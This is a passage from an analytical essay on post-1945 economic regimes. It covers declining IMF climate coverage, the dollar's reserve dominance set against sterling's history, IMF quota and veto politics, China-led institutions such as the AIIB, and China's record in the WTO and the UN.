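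The change reached the Fund's reports on individual countries. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Surveillance*, the share of reports with at least five moderate or substantive discussions of climate peaked at almost 80 per cent after 2021 and fell below 50 per cent in 2025. *Surveillance* attributes the drop to lower priority for climate "in some capitals", weaker signals from inside the Fund, and management's instructions to narrow the reports. It does not name the United States. Some of the earlier coverage was padding, because staff had felt pressure to mention climate, but 89 per cent of the country authorities surveyed said the coverage had improved their understanding. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office records that when the Fund's Board discussed the evaluation in 2026, a few directors thought climate might have crowded out core work, while most wanted continued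 support for work on climate. The drop in coverage had moved the Fund towards its largest shareholder's position and away from what most directors said they wanted.

Some of the new agenda probably had wider support. In July 2026 the Fund's strategy director listed five priorities: managing shocks, reducing external imbalances (large trade surpluses and deficits), identifying debt risks, guarding financial stability and tailoring its loans. Climate was not among them, though IMF (2026) still mentions it as a source of pressure on economies. Imbalances were also a priority for the American presidency of the G20 and the French presidency of the G7, and they are closer than climate to what the Fund's founders had in mind.

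American support remained conditional. The United States had still not ratified the latest quota increase when finance ministers met in April 2026, and Bretton Woods Project (2026) reports that the ministers failed to agree on a joint statement for the eighth time. Treasury Secretary Bessent did not attend the annual meetings in Bangkok that October (Reuters, *Bessent, del Tesoro EE.UU., no asistirá a reuniones del FMI*, 2026). In a written statement, he credited the Fund with "getting back to basics" but warned that it must speak up about other countries' distortive policies "or risk being sidelined" (Newsroom America, *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). He also wanted closer scrutiny of exchange rates, which the Fund was founded to oversee (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*, 2026).

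The Fund still criticises the United States. *IMF calls for US to cut deficits amid bond woes* (Lawder and Shalal, 2026) reports that, on the day of Bessent's statement, Georgieva said the country could not grow its way out of its public debt without changes to taxes or spending. Such warnings may have limited reach. In May 2026 an Atlantic Council article argued that the Fund's country reports already showed how American and Chinese policies affect other economies, but that its main publications and speeches made too little use of those findings. It proposed a standing requirement to use them and safeguards to stop internal review from weakening the reports.

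## Why did the dollar keep its place when sterling lost its own?

The dollar still makes up more than half of the world's foreign-exchange reserves, although no treaty requires central banks to hold it. These reserves are the foreign money and bonds that central banks keep to pay for imports or support their own currencies. Sterling had a similar share before the First World War and now has less than 5 per cent. The usual explanation for such long leads, and for their sudden loss, is the network effect, in which a currency becomes more useful to each person as more people use it.

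### Why traders want the currency that others use

A Chilean mine that sells copper to a South Korean factory could ask for payment in pesos or won. Few banks trade pesos directly for won, but many trade each for dollars, so both companies usually pay less if they use dollars. Their trade also makes the dollar market slightly larger and cheaper for the next pair of companies.

The economists Gita Gopinath and Jeremy Stein describe a feedback loop, which Vicquéry (2022) summarises in *The Rise and Fall of Global Currencies over Two Centuries*. Companies that trade in dollars want safe dollar savings. Their demand lowers the interest rate on dollar loans, so more companies borrow and set prices in dollars. Central banks then want dollar reserves too, because the dollar exchange rate affects their countries' trade more than any other.

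A simple model shows how much protection this gives the leading currency. Suppose that a currency is worth *q* + *n*·*s* to a user, where *q* is its own quality (how safe and stable it is), *s* is its share of total use, and *n* is the strength of the network effect. If there are only two currencies, the rival's share is 1 − *s*, and users stay with the leader as long as

*q*(leader) + *n*·*s* > *q*(rival) + *n*(1 − *s*)

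The leader therefore keeps its place as long as its quality is less than *n*(2*s* − 1) below the rival's. If *n* is 10, a leader with 80 per cent of the market can be up to 6 units worse than its rival. With 57 per cent it can be only 1.4 units worse, and with 50 per cent it can't be worse at all. These numbers are illustrative, since quality has no natural unit and the 10 is arbitrary.

Now suppose the leader is 3 units worse. It is safe at any share above 65 per cent. If a war or a devaluation pushes it below that, the remaining users do better by leaving, and each departure gives the others more reason to follow. In this model, a leading currency therefore lasts well after a rival becomes better, then loses its position quickly. Nor can two currencies share the market for long, because a small gain by either would attract everyone else.

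### When did the dollar overtake sterling?

For decades, sterling seemed to fit the first prediction well. Triffin estimated in the 1960s that it made up about 80 per cent of the world's currency reserves in 1928 and still about 70 per cent in 1938. Later economists concluded that the dollar overtook it only after the Second World War. The American economy had passed Britain's in size in the late nineteenth century, so sterling appeared to have outlasted British economic leadership by more than half a century.

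Triffin never explained where his figures came from. Central banks between the wars published their total reserves but not the currencies in them. Eichengreen and Flandreau (2008), in *The Rise and Fall of the Dollar*, found records in the central banks' archives covering about 80 per cent of the world total. In these records, the dollar first overtook sterling in the mid-1920s and widened its lead over the rest of the decade. Sterling recovered in the 1930s. For much of the period between the wars, the two currencies had roughly equal shares.

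Bond data give a similar date. In *When did the dollar overtake sterling as the leading international currency?*, Chitu, Eichengreen and Mehl (2012) looked at the currencies in which borrowers issued bonds on world markets and found that the dollar was ahead of sterling by 1929. They attribute this mainly to the growth of American financial markets.

Trade credit is a better place to look for network effects than reserves. Traders gain much more from using the same currency as one another than central banks do from holding the same reserves, and a central bank has good reason to spread its risks. Eichengreen and Flandreau (2010) therefore studied trade credit in *The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England*. An exporter usually wants its money before the goods arrive. Before 1914, an American exporter took its shipping documents to a local bank, which arranged for a London bank to guarantee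 the payment. Investors would buy the guaranteed bill, known as an acceptance, and the Bank of England would buy it if nobody else did. The United States was the leading trading nation by 1912, but it still financed its trade in sterling.

The dollar at first had almost no international role, partly because American law stopped national banks from opening branches abroad or dealing in acceptances. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 removed both restrictions and created a central bank, which then bought acceptances in New York to build up the market. Within ten years, the dollar was at least sterling's equal in trade credit.

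This change could have happened quickly even if network effects were strong, because a large enough gap in quality would displace a dominant currency. The First World War had left Britain heavily in debt and forced it to suspend the gold standard, so sterling's quality had fallen just as the dollar's was rising. The long period of sharing is harder to reconcile with the model, because sterling and the dollar split both reserves and trade credit through the 1920s, when traders should have been converging on one currency.

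### Sterling's recovery and managed decline

Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, and the pound fell sharply. The Bank of France lost so much on its sterling that the French government had to rescue it, and the bank then began selling its dollars too. Foreign currencies fell from 36 per cent of the world's reserves in 1929–30 to 8 per cent in 1932, with gold making up the rest, according to Eichengreen and Flandreau. When the United States devalued the dollar in 1933, sterling regained first place among reserve currencies, but countries now held far less foreign currency in reserve.

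Many countries that traded mainly with Britain, including most of its empire and several Scandinavian states, also continued to use sterling. They had kept their currencies fixed to the pound when it fell, so sterling reserves held their value in these countries' own currencies. The group became known as the sterling area.

The Second World War turned this loose group into a system of legal controls. Members could pay one another freely, but they restricted payments to outsiders and handed the dollars they earned to a common pool in London. Britain also bought wartime supplies from India, Egypt and others by crediting them with sterling that they could not freely spend. By 1945 it owed about £3.5 billion in such balances, several times its own gold and dollar reserves. Sterling's large share of world reserves just after the war therefore partly reflected British debts, which the holders could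 not exchange for dollars.

In July 1947 Britain let holders convert newly earned sterling into dollars, as it had promised in return for an American loan. So many did that Britain suspended convertibility after five weeks. For the next twenty years, British governments released the wartime sterling balances gradually and kept some of the controls. The dollar permanently overtook sterling in reserves in the 1950s.

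Another devaluation in 1967 made sterling's remaining holders likely to sell. Under the Basel agreements of 1968, other central banks offered Britain $2 billion in credit, and Britain guaranteed the dollar value of most of the sterling that foreign governments held. In return, the governments holding sterling promised to keep a minimum share of their reserves in it. The sterling area effectively ended in 1972, when Britain floated the pound and extended its exchange controls to most of the other members. The guarantees expired in 1974.

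Sterling's slow decline after 1945 is poor evidence that network effects are strong, because Britain first used controls to keep holders from leaving and later had to insure them against losses to persuade them to stay.

### A lead without precedent

Records of reserves are patchy before 1914, so Vicquéry measured the influence of each leading currency by how closely other countries' currencies moved with it. He used exchange rates going back to 1825, many of them weekly prices from the London market. If the Portuguese currency followed the pound most of the time and the French franc the rest, he would count Portugal partly towards each. He then weighted the countries by the size of their economies.

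By this measure, no currency has ever had as large and lasting a lead as the dollar has had since 1945. The franc came close to the pound in the years before 1865 and led in the 1930s. The German mark briefly passed the pound twice around German unification, and the dollar did so in the mid-1920s. The measure shows which currencies governments and markets followed, which can differ from the currencies people held or used for trade.

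The existing estimates of reserves also show a less secure pound. The economic historian Peter Lindert derived them from published accounts, but he could not assign a substantial part of the reserves to any currency. The table shows the model applied to these estimates. With several currencies, the leader's margin over its nearest rival is *n* times the difference between their shares.

| | Leader | Nearest rival | Leader's margin if *n* = 10 |
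|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Sterling, 64% | Franc and mark, 15% each | 4.9 |
| 1913 | Sterling, 48% | Franc, 31% | 1.7 |
| Mid-2026 | Dollar, 57% | Euro, 21% | 3.6 |

The dollar's margin is well above the 1.4 that the two-currency model gives for a share of 57 per cent, because several currencies share the other 43 per cent. Sterling's margin had already shrunk before the war, but largely because one country, Russia, borrowed heavily from France and kept much of the money in Paris.

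Vicquéry offers two explanations for the dollar's unusual lead. Network effects may have become stronger, or economists who study only the dollar's era may underestimate how easily several currencies could share its role. A third possibility is that the dollar has not faced a better rival. In the 1920s sterling competed with the currency of a larger economy that had more gold and less foreign debt. When the dollar lost its link to gold in 1971, West Germany and Japan had much smaller financial markets and did not want foreigners to hold large amounts of their currencies. The euro did not exist until 1999, and euro-area governments still issue most of their bonds separately. China restricts the movement of money across its borders.

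Even a weak network effect could have kept the dollar ahead if its rivals were never much better. The dollar is also not a clear case of a regime outlasting its founder's dominance, since it is doubtful that the United States has declined in finance.

### The dollar's share in 2026

The dollar made up 56.70 per cent of foreign-exchange reserves in the second quarter of 2026, down from 57.18 per cent in the first, according to the IMF's latest figures, released on 30 September and reported in EconoTimes' *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The share was nearly 71 per cent in 2001, according to ProPakistani's *US Dollar's Share of Global Reserves Falls to 30-Year Low* (2026), so it has fallen by a little over half a percentage point a year. It was lower than it is now in the early 1990s, and then recovered.

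Quarterly changes in the dollar's share of reserves can be misleading because the IMF values all reserves in dollars. Suppose a central bank holds $60 and euros worth $40. If the euro rises by 10 per cent, the euros are worth $44 and the dollar's share drops from 60 to 57.7 per cent, although the bank has neither bought nor sold anything. This happened on a large scale in the second quarter of 2025, when the dollar's share fell from 57.79 to 56.32 per cent. *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz, 2025) attributes 92 per cent of the fall to exchange rates.

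A year later, price changes hid a real shift from the dollar to the euro, because the euro weakened and European bonds lost value while American bonds gained. Bank of America's analysts estimate that without these changes the dollar's share would have fallen by 0.94 percentage points, about twice the published figure, and the euro's would have risen by 1.35, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Bank of America* (2026). They also estimate that central banks made net purchases of about $220 billion of euro assets and net sales of only about $8 billion of dollar assets. They call it the first significant move from the dollar into another traditional reserve currency. Brooks, in *Trends in Global FX Reserve Management*, had made similar adjustments for 2017 to mid-2025 and found a gradual move out of the dollar, but into smaller currencies such as the Australian and Canadian dollars and the yuan. A single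 quarter of heavy euro buying is not enough to establish a new trend.

Gold has gained far more than any currency. It made up 27 per cent of official reserves at the end of 2025, compared with 22 per cent for American government bonds and 15 per cent for the euro, according to European Central Bank figures in Xinhua's *Gold surpasses U.S. Treasuries, euro in global official reserves* (2026). Dollar assets of all kinds still made up the largest share, at 42 per cent, according to The Northern Miner's *Gold overtakes US Treasuries in global reserve shift*. The IMF's figure of about 57 per cent is higher because it excludes gold.

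Gold's share of reserves grew mostly because its price rose by around 30 per cent in 2024 and 60 per cent in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ECB says gold now exceeds US Treasuries in official reserves*. If gold starts at 20 per cent of reserves and its price rises by 60 per cent, its share reaches almost 29 per cent without any purchases. Central banks bought about 850 tonnes in 2025, less than their average for the previous three years.

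Reserves are also a shrinking part of what governments own abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) reports that the world's stock of dollar reserves has hardly changed in ten years, while state banks and public pension funds have built up large foreign holdings. China's state banks now have almost as many foreign assets as its central bank. A government can therefore move dollars from its central bank to another state institution, which lowers its reserves without reducing the country's use of the dollar.

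### A lock-in that users can undo

The dollar is entrenched more by the separate choices of central banks, companies and investors than by a treaty, which is why it could survive the end of the American promise to exchange dollars for gold. But the United States also has no formal way to stop holders from switching to other currencies, such as a veto over a central bank's decision to buy euros. Governments may take years to renegotiate a treaty, whereas holders of a currency can sell it in days, and they have reason to sell early if they expect others to sell.

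American policy can make the dollar a worse reserve asset for some holders and not for others. When the United States and its allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, they made dollars riskier for any government that might one day face sanctions. Such a government can avoid this risk by holding gold in its own vaults. In a World Gold Council survey of 76 central banks, which EconoTimes reports, 74 per cent expected the dollar's share of reserves to be lower in five years, though respondents may expect a decline without planning to sell dollars themselves.

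In the model, the danger to the dollar depends on where its users go. If 12 points of its share went to the euro, its margin would fall from 3.6 to 1.2, and a modest difference in quality might then tip the market. If the same 12 points were scattered among small currencies, the margin would still be 2.4. The gradual diversification that Brooks describes is therefore less threatening than sustained euro buying like that of 2026 would be. Even then, the interwar years suggest that the dollar might share its role rather than lose it entirely. Judging by what helped the dollar in the 1920s, a large common market in euro-area government bonds would probably do more to bring about a shared role than further purchases of gold, which hardly anyone uses to price or pay for trade.

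## Can a regime move votes from old powers to new ones?

A government that wants more votes in the IMF has to persuade the members that already hold them, whereas a central bank can swap its dollars for euros on its own. The United States can block a change in votes by itself. Even so, members have moved votes several times, most notably in a reform they agreed in 2010.

### How quotas set votes

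A member's quota sets its subscription, access to loans, share of any general issue of special drawing rights (SDRs), and most of its votes, according to the IMF (2026). The Fund measures quotas in SDRs, each worth about $1.34 in 2026.

According to the IMF, every member gets the same number of basic votes, which together make up 5.502 per cent of the total, plus one vote for each SDR 100,000 of quota. The United States has 831,401 votes, of which only about 1,460 are basic. Before the 2010 reform took effect, the Pacific state of Tuvalu had 755 votes, nearly all of them basic.

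Since 2008 members have used a formula to judge what each quota should be. With the weights the IMF gives, it is

calculated share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the member's share of the world total. GDP is a weighted average, with 60 per cent of the weight on GDP at market exchange rates and 40 per cent on GDP at purchasing power parity. Openness is the sum of a member's payments to foreigners and receipts from them. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, which suggests how likely it is to need a loan. The exponent of 0.95 favours small members, since it raises a share of 20 per cent by about 8 per cent and a share of 0.1 per cent by about 41 per cent. The Fund then scales all the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

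The formula only guides negotiators. A member's quota cannot change without its consent, and few governments would consent to a cut, so members usually shift shares by raising the total and giving some countries more of the increase. Suppose two members have quotas of 60 and 40. If the total doubles, and the larger member gets 40 of the new 100 and the smaller gets 60, each ends up with 100. The larger member's share has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent, although its quota has grown.

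### Votes and economic size

The quota shares below come from the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), and the vote shares come from an IMF table. The exceptions are the American quota share and India's vote share, which are derived from the rules above. The output shares are approximate figures for 2025.

| | Quota | Votes | Output, market rates | Output, purchasing power |
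|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4% | 16.5% | 26% | 15% |
| China | 6.4% | 6.1% | 16–17% | 20% |
| Japan | 6.5% | 6.1% | 4% | 3% |
| India | 2.8% | 2.6% | 3–4% | 8% |

By the formula's blend of GDP measures, the United States produces about 22 per cent of world output and China about 18 per cent. Both have a smaller share of votes than of output, and the gap is much larger for China. Japan and many European countries have a larger share of votes than of output. Belgium's quota, for example, is larger than Indonesia's, although Indonesia's economy is about twice the size at market rates. The openness term helps Belgium because its trade with its neighbours counts as foreign trade.

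*Reimagining the IMF*, a critique of the quota system, argues that neither the 2010 reform nor the 2023 review corrected a bias towards high-income countries. That is right about the group as a whole, but China could gain a great deal of voting power from Europe and Japan without the United States losing any.

China also lends the Fund more than its votes reflect. Besides quotas, the Fund can draw on the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a set of standing credit lines from 40 participants, and on separate loans from individual governments and central banks. China provides 8.7 per cent of the NAB and 10.9 per cent of the separate loans. Neither kind of loan gives the lender extra votes on the Fund's general business.

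### How far could the American share fall?

A simple majority of votes is enough for most IMF decisions, including loans to members, and the Executive Board usually decides by consensus. Changing quotas, issuing SDRs and amending the Articles of Agreement need 85 per cent of the votes. A member with more than 15 per cent can therefore block them, and only the United States has that much.

The United States has kept its veto partly because members raised the threshold. In 1944, when the United States was due to have about a third of the votes, the founders set the threshold at 80 per cent. Members raised it to 85 per cent for general quota changes in 1969 and for amendments in 1978. By then the American share had fallen close to 20 per cent, the point at which the old rule would have ended the veto.

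The American share can now fall by only 1.5 points, from 16.5 to 15 per cent, before the United States loses its veto. If the United States kept its present quota while others received new ones, the total would have to grow by about 10 per cent, or SDR 47 billion, to bring that about. If all of that growth went to China, its quota would rise from about SDR 30 billion to 78 billion, just short of the American 83 billion. The United States could thus let China's quota nearly match its own and still keep its veto.

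Rising powers can also block changes if they vote together. The five countries in the BRICS group until 2023 (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have just over 14 per cent of the votes. The group's ten members in 2025 had nearly 17 per cent. They disagree about many things, so this veto is much less dependable than a single government's veto.

### The five-year wait for the 2010 reform

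After the financial crisis of 2008, the Fund needed more money to lend, and the large emerging economies had money to offer. On 15 December 2010 its Board of Governors, which represents every member, approved doubling quotas from about SDR 238.5 billion to about SDR 477 billion, according to IMF figures. The unequal increases moved more than six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing countries.

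China gained most, rising from sixth place to third as its share grew from 4.0 to 6.4 per cent. Brazil, India and Russia joined it among the ten largest members. Saudi Arabia's share fell from 2.9 to 2.1 per cent, Germany's from 6.1 to 5.6 and Belgium's from 1.9 to 1.3. The founder, the United States, was due to lose little, with its share of votes falling only from 16.73 to 16.48 per cent, according to the IMF.

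The reform still needed a second American approval. The quota increase required the consent of members with 70 per cent of quotas, but the governors had tied it to an amendment that would make every seat on the Executive Board elective. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*, that amendment required acceptance by three-fifths of members with 85 per cent of the votes. American law requires Congress to authorise both a larger quota and an amendment.

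Members had hoped to complete the reform by October 2012. The Obama administration asked Congress for approval in 2013, but legislators left the request out of a spending bill in January 2014, and Senate leaders dropped it from a bill to aid Ukraine that March. Some Republicans objected to the risk to public money and to the Fund's large loans in Europe. Congress approved the reform in December 2015, in another spending bill, and pressed the Fund to repeal the exemption that had allowed its 2010 loan to Greece. By 21 January 2016, 149 members with 94.04 per cent of the votes had accepted the amendment. Without the United States, they would have had less than 78 per cent. The reform took effect on 26 January 2016.

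Between 2010 and 2016, China's share of world output at market exchange rates grew from about 9 to 15 per cent. The reform moved votes in the right direction, but its target was out of date before it took effect.

### A larger Fund with the same shares

The next review, the fifteenth, ended in February 2020 without a quota increase. The sixteenth ended on 15 December 2023 with a 50 per cent increase for every member. This increase would raise total quotas from about SDR 476 billion to 716 billion, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (2026), and allow the Fund to borrow less. Since every quota would grow by the same percentage, shares would hardly change. The United States had favoured this approach, which put off any decision about China's share.

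A different split need not have threatened the American veto. If members had divided the new quotas according to the formula's blend of GDP measures, China's share would have risen from 6.4 to about 10 per cent. The American share would also have risen, from 17.4 to nearly 19 per cent, so Washington's reluctance to see China gain was about China's influence. Japan and much of Europe would have lost share, which gave them their own reasons to prefer equal increases.

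The increase takes effect only when members with at least 85 per cent of quotas consent. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ* (2025) reports that 109 members with 70.22 per cent had done so at the end of April 2025. The IMF reported that by 29 October, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had consented, including China, Russia and Iran. Italy, Mexico, Argentina and the United States had not. Even if every member except the United States had consented, the total would have reached only 82.6 per cent, so the increase could not take effect without US consent.

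The Executive Board extended the deadline for members' consent four times, by six months each time, from 15 November 2024 to 15 November 2026. It approved the last extension on 8 May 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). A month before that deadline, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the administration was still seeking approval from Congress, Newsroom America reported.

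The Trump administration had asked Congress to approve the quota increase in two successive budgets. Debevoise and Bombassaro (2026) argue in *The President’s FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions* that the first request failed largely because of a dispute over accounting. The Treasury treats a larger quota as an exchange of assets with no budget cost, since the United States receives a claim on the Fund for what it pays in. The Congressional Budget Office had assigned it a cost, but lowered its estimate in 2026. Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026) reports that in April Georgieva, the Fund's managing director, said she was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase within the year.

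In June, French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, proposed using the annual defence bill to let the United States accept an extra SDR 41.5 billion of quota, subject to a separate vote on the money. His *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would also make American representatives oppose a larger weight for China's currency in the basket that sets the SDR's value, unless the Treasury reported that China had met several conditions. These included not manipulating its exchange rate and cooperating on poor countries' debts.

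The quota increase stalled because, as a foreign commitment, it had to compete for time and votes in a legislature with other priorities. Fear of losing power cannot explain the delay. The increase leaves the American veto intact and gives no country more power relative to the others, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out. A regime that needs its founder's legislature to ratify every adjustment can therefore fall behind even when the founder's government supports the change.

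### The Diriyah principles

The Fund must review quotas at least every five years, so the seventeenth review is due by December 2028. Members had asked the Executive Board to develop, by June 2025, ways to realign quota shares, possibly with a new formula. In April 2025, their representatives instead asked the Board, in the Diriyah Declaration, to agree on general principles first. The Board took up eight principles in April 2026. On 17 April, the Fund's ministerial committee endorsed them and called for members to approve the sixteenth review without further delay (IMF, 2026).

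Under the principles, quota shares should "better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy", and reforms should protect the poorest members. But reform should be gradual and "widely acceptable", and no single review should change any member's share excessively. The IMF text contains no target, formula or deadline for realignment, and it records disagreement among members about whether the 2008 formula still works. It also uses the 2025 Executive Board as a "baseline reference", which gives governments that already have seats an argument for keeping them.

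If "excessive" meant more than China gained in the 2010 reform, about 2.4 points, China would need five reviews to raise its quota share to its present share of output. At one review every five years, that would take until the late 2040s. China's share of output will change in the meantime, and the principles do not set such a limit, but they do allow a very slow adjustment.

Bessent's position could slow the shift in votes. He said in October 2026 that the Fund had sufficient resources, that future reviews should depend on how much it needs, and that any realignment should be based on a new formula. Members normally shift shares by dividing up an increase in quotas, so they may have few chances to do so if the Fund needs no more money. But a formula that gave more weight to GDP would favour both the United States and China, so the two largest economies have some basis for a deal.

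### Banks and reserves outside the Fund

While Congress delayed the 2010 reform, emerging economies founded three institutions of their own.

| | Purpose | China's votes | Power to block major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Development Bank | Loans for infrastructure and development | One-fifth at its founding | No member alone |
| BRICS reserve arrangement | Emergency foreign currency | About 40% | Any member, where consensus applies |
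| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) | Loans for infrastructure | About 26.5% | China alone |

The five BRICS countries signed the agreements for the first two in Fortaleza, Brazil, in July 2014. Each founder of the New Development Bank, which is based in Shanghai, subscribed $10 billion and received the same number of votes. The founders must keep at least 55 per cent of the votes between them, and no other member may have more than 7 per cent. The bank has since admitted other countries, including Bangladesh, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Algeria, and by mid-2025 had approved about $40 billion of loans.

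Members of the reserve arrangement pledged a total of $100 billion: $41 billion from China, $18 billion each from Brazil, Russia and India, and $5 billion from South Africa. Their central banks keep the money until a member asks for it. Brazil could borrow up to $18 billion, but only 30 per cent of that, or $5.4 billion, without an IMF programme. The founders wanted the IMF to judge whether a borrower's policies were sound, so the arrangement supplements the IMF much more than it replaces it. No member borrowed from the arrangement in its first ten years.

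The AIIB is the largest of the three. China proposed it in October 2013, and the United States discouraged its allies from joining. Britain applied in March 2015, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, ten days before the IMF reform took effect. By 2025 it had approved more than $60 billion of financing and about 110 members, but the United States and Japan have not joined.

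China protected itself in the AIIB much as the United States had in the IMF. Major decisions need 75 per cent of the votes, so China can block them as long as it has more than 25 per cent. It holds about 1.5 points more than it needs, a margin similar to the American one in the IMF. The AIIB also works closely with older development banks, and it financed three of its first four projects jointly with the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank or the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the AIIB and the New Development Bank suspended new business in Russia, partly because they borrow from international investors and needed to keep their trust.

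### Did the delay cause the new institutions?

Nathan Sheets, the US Treasury's under secretary for international affairs during the later part of the delay, said that it had contributed to their creation. The founders' words partly support him. In Fortaleza, the BRICS leaders said they were "disappointed and seriously concerned" that the 2010 reform was not in force. A rising power that had negotiated for more votes and then waited years for one legislature to allow them had good reason to seek influence elsewhere.

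An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, argued that China would have built the AIIB anyway. The timing partly supports this view, since BRICS leaders were already discussing a development bank in March 2012, seven months before the IMF reform missed its target date. The AIIB and the New Development Bank also differ from the IMF in function, because they finance infrastructure such as roads and power stations. More votes in the IMF would not have funded such projects or given China's construction companies more work abroad.

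The delay probably affected how other governments received the AIIB more than it affected China's decision to found it. It weakened Washington's case that China should work through the existing institutions, and made it easier for American allies to join the AIIB. The reserve arrangement is the most closely connected to the dispute over IMF votes because it does a similar job to the Fund, yet its founders made most of its money depend on the Fund's approval.

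The AIIB continued to grow after 2016, once China had its larger quota, which suggests that grievance over votes was not its only support. But, as Keohane's argument implies, a bank with staff, capital and borrowers would probably have kept going even if that grievance had been the main reason for founding it, so its growth does not settle whether it was. The five-year delay could therefore have left rising powers with a lasting outside option, even though Congress eventually approved the reform.

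## Has China joined, reformed or challenged the post-1945 order?

While China waited for the US Congress to approve its larger IMF quota, it lent the Fund extra money and founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. A loyal member, a reformer or a rival might have done this, so we can only tell them apart by deciding beforehand how each would behave.

A state has joined a regime if it takes part and follows the rules, even when they hurt its interests. It is reforming the regime if it seeks more say under the same rules. It is challenging the regime if it breaks the rules or builds a rival meant to displace it. An intention to displace is hard to prove, but it can be suggested by whether the new body does the same job as the old one, whether its members have to leave the old one, and whether its founder starts paying less into the old one.

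### Four explanations of China's conduct

In *China in a World of Orders*, Johnston (2019) argues that there are separate orders for military affairs, trade, human rights, the environment, information and other matters, rather than a single American-led order for China to join or overthrow. He finds that China strongly supports the order based on state sovereignty, broadly supports those for trade and finance, and opposes efforts to spread liberal democracy or keep information moving freely across borders. Some of these orders also conflict, since a government can't fully respect the norm against interfering in other states while helping to enforce human rights inside them.

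Judging each area separately could miss a plan that connects them. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi drew on Communist Party texts to argue that China has worked since the end of the Cold War to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally. In his account, China joined regional bodies and the World Trade Organization (WTO) partly to limit what Washington could do to it, then began building its own institutions after the 2008 financial crisis made the United States look weaker. The timing of the AIIB fits this account. But if joining, reforming and building rivals to existing institutions can all be steps in the plan, hardly anything China does could count as evidence against his argument.

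Other scholars explain China's approach to the international order through its domestic politics. Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, argue that Communist Party rule conflicts with many liberal principles but could coexist with an order that mainly protects sovereignty. They expect China to be least flexible on matters central to the Party's survival, such as territory and control of information.

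Kastner, Pearson and Rector explain the variation by bargaining power. A rising power invests in a regime when its outside options are poor. When they are good, it holds out for better terms if the regime cannot function without it, and otherwise leaves the work of maintaining it to others. Suppose a regime is worth 40 to China and its outside option is worth 10. China should be willing to contribute up to 30 to keep the regime going. If the outside option improves to 35, it should contribute no more than 5, and if the other members need its participation badly, it can demand concessions for staying. In their book, they argue that China moved from accepting existing arrangements to holding out in global finance, but from holding out to investing in climate negotiations.

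### Trade

China joined the WTO in December 2001 after 15 years of talks. It accepted harsher terms than most members did, including a 12-year period in which other countries could use special safeguards against its exports. Its average tariff fell from about 15 per cent to under 10, while its share of world goods exports rose from about 4 per cent to about 15.

By the end of 2025, other members of the World Trade Organization had brought about 50 complaints against China, and China had brought about 30. When China loses a case, it usually changes the measure, but sometimes slowly or only in form. After the United States won a case about card payments in 2012, eight years passed before an American card network got a licence to operate in China, through a joint venture. China ended its export quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, after losing a case in 2014.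 In April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, and defended the requirement as a security measure.

The larger complaint is about subsidies, where the WTO's rules fit China's economy badly. The rules cover support from a government or "public body", but in 2011 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that state ownership alone does not make a company a public body. This made it harder to challenge cheap loans from China's state banks or cheap steel from its state mills. China had won the argument in the WTO's own courts, so it was not breaking the rules, but the ruling protected practices that the founders of the trade regime had hardly foreseen.

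Since the United States disabled the WTO's appeals system in 2019, China has joined the European Union and others in a substitute system. China's State Council Information Office also points to China's promise not to seek new special treatment as a developing country in WTO negotiations (*More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, 2026). On this record, China has joined the trade regime, though it follows the wording of the rules more reliably than their purpose.

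### The United Nations

China paid less than 1 per cent of the UN's regular budget in 2000 and now pays just over 20 per cent, close to the American share of 22 per cent. The UN sets these shares mainly by national income, so the increase reflects China's economic growth more than its generosity. China's State Council Information Office says that China has paid in full, though in some recent years it has paid so late that the UN was short of cash for months. The office also reports that China has sent more than 50,000 peacekeepers to 29 operations and is the largest troop contributor among the Security Council's permanent members, though the other four send few troops.

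China has cast about 20 Security Council vetoes since the People's Republic took over the Chinese seat in 1971, most of them since 2007 and usually alongside Russia. The United States has cast more than 80 in the same period. The Charter allows vetoes, so casting them does not break the rules.

A better test came in March 2022, when the General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5. The invasion broke the norm of territorial integrity, which China says it values most. China abstained, so it did not reject the norm, but it was unwilling to offend Russia, a partner, by defending it.

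China has also sought more influence inside the UN. For a time around 2020, Chinese nationals headed four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies, more than nationals of any other country. China says it wants more Security Council seats for developing countries, but it has opposed a permanent seat for Japan and has not backed a plan that would give one to India. China has joined the UN and is trying to reform it, but not in ways that would help its Asian rivals.

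China's record on human rights fits the three answers less well. China has served six terms on the UN Human Rights Council. It signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. In August 2022 the UN's human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. That October, China and its supporters defeated a proposal to debate the report, by 19 votes to 17 with 11 abstentions.

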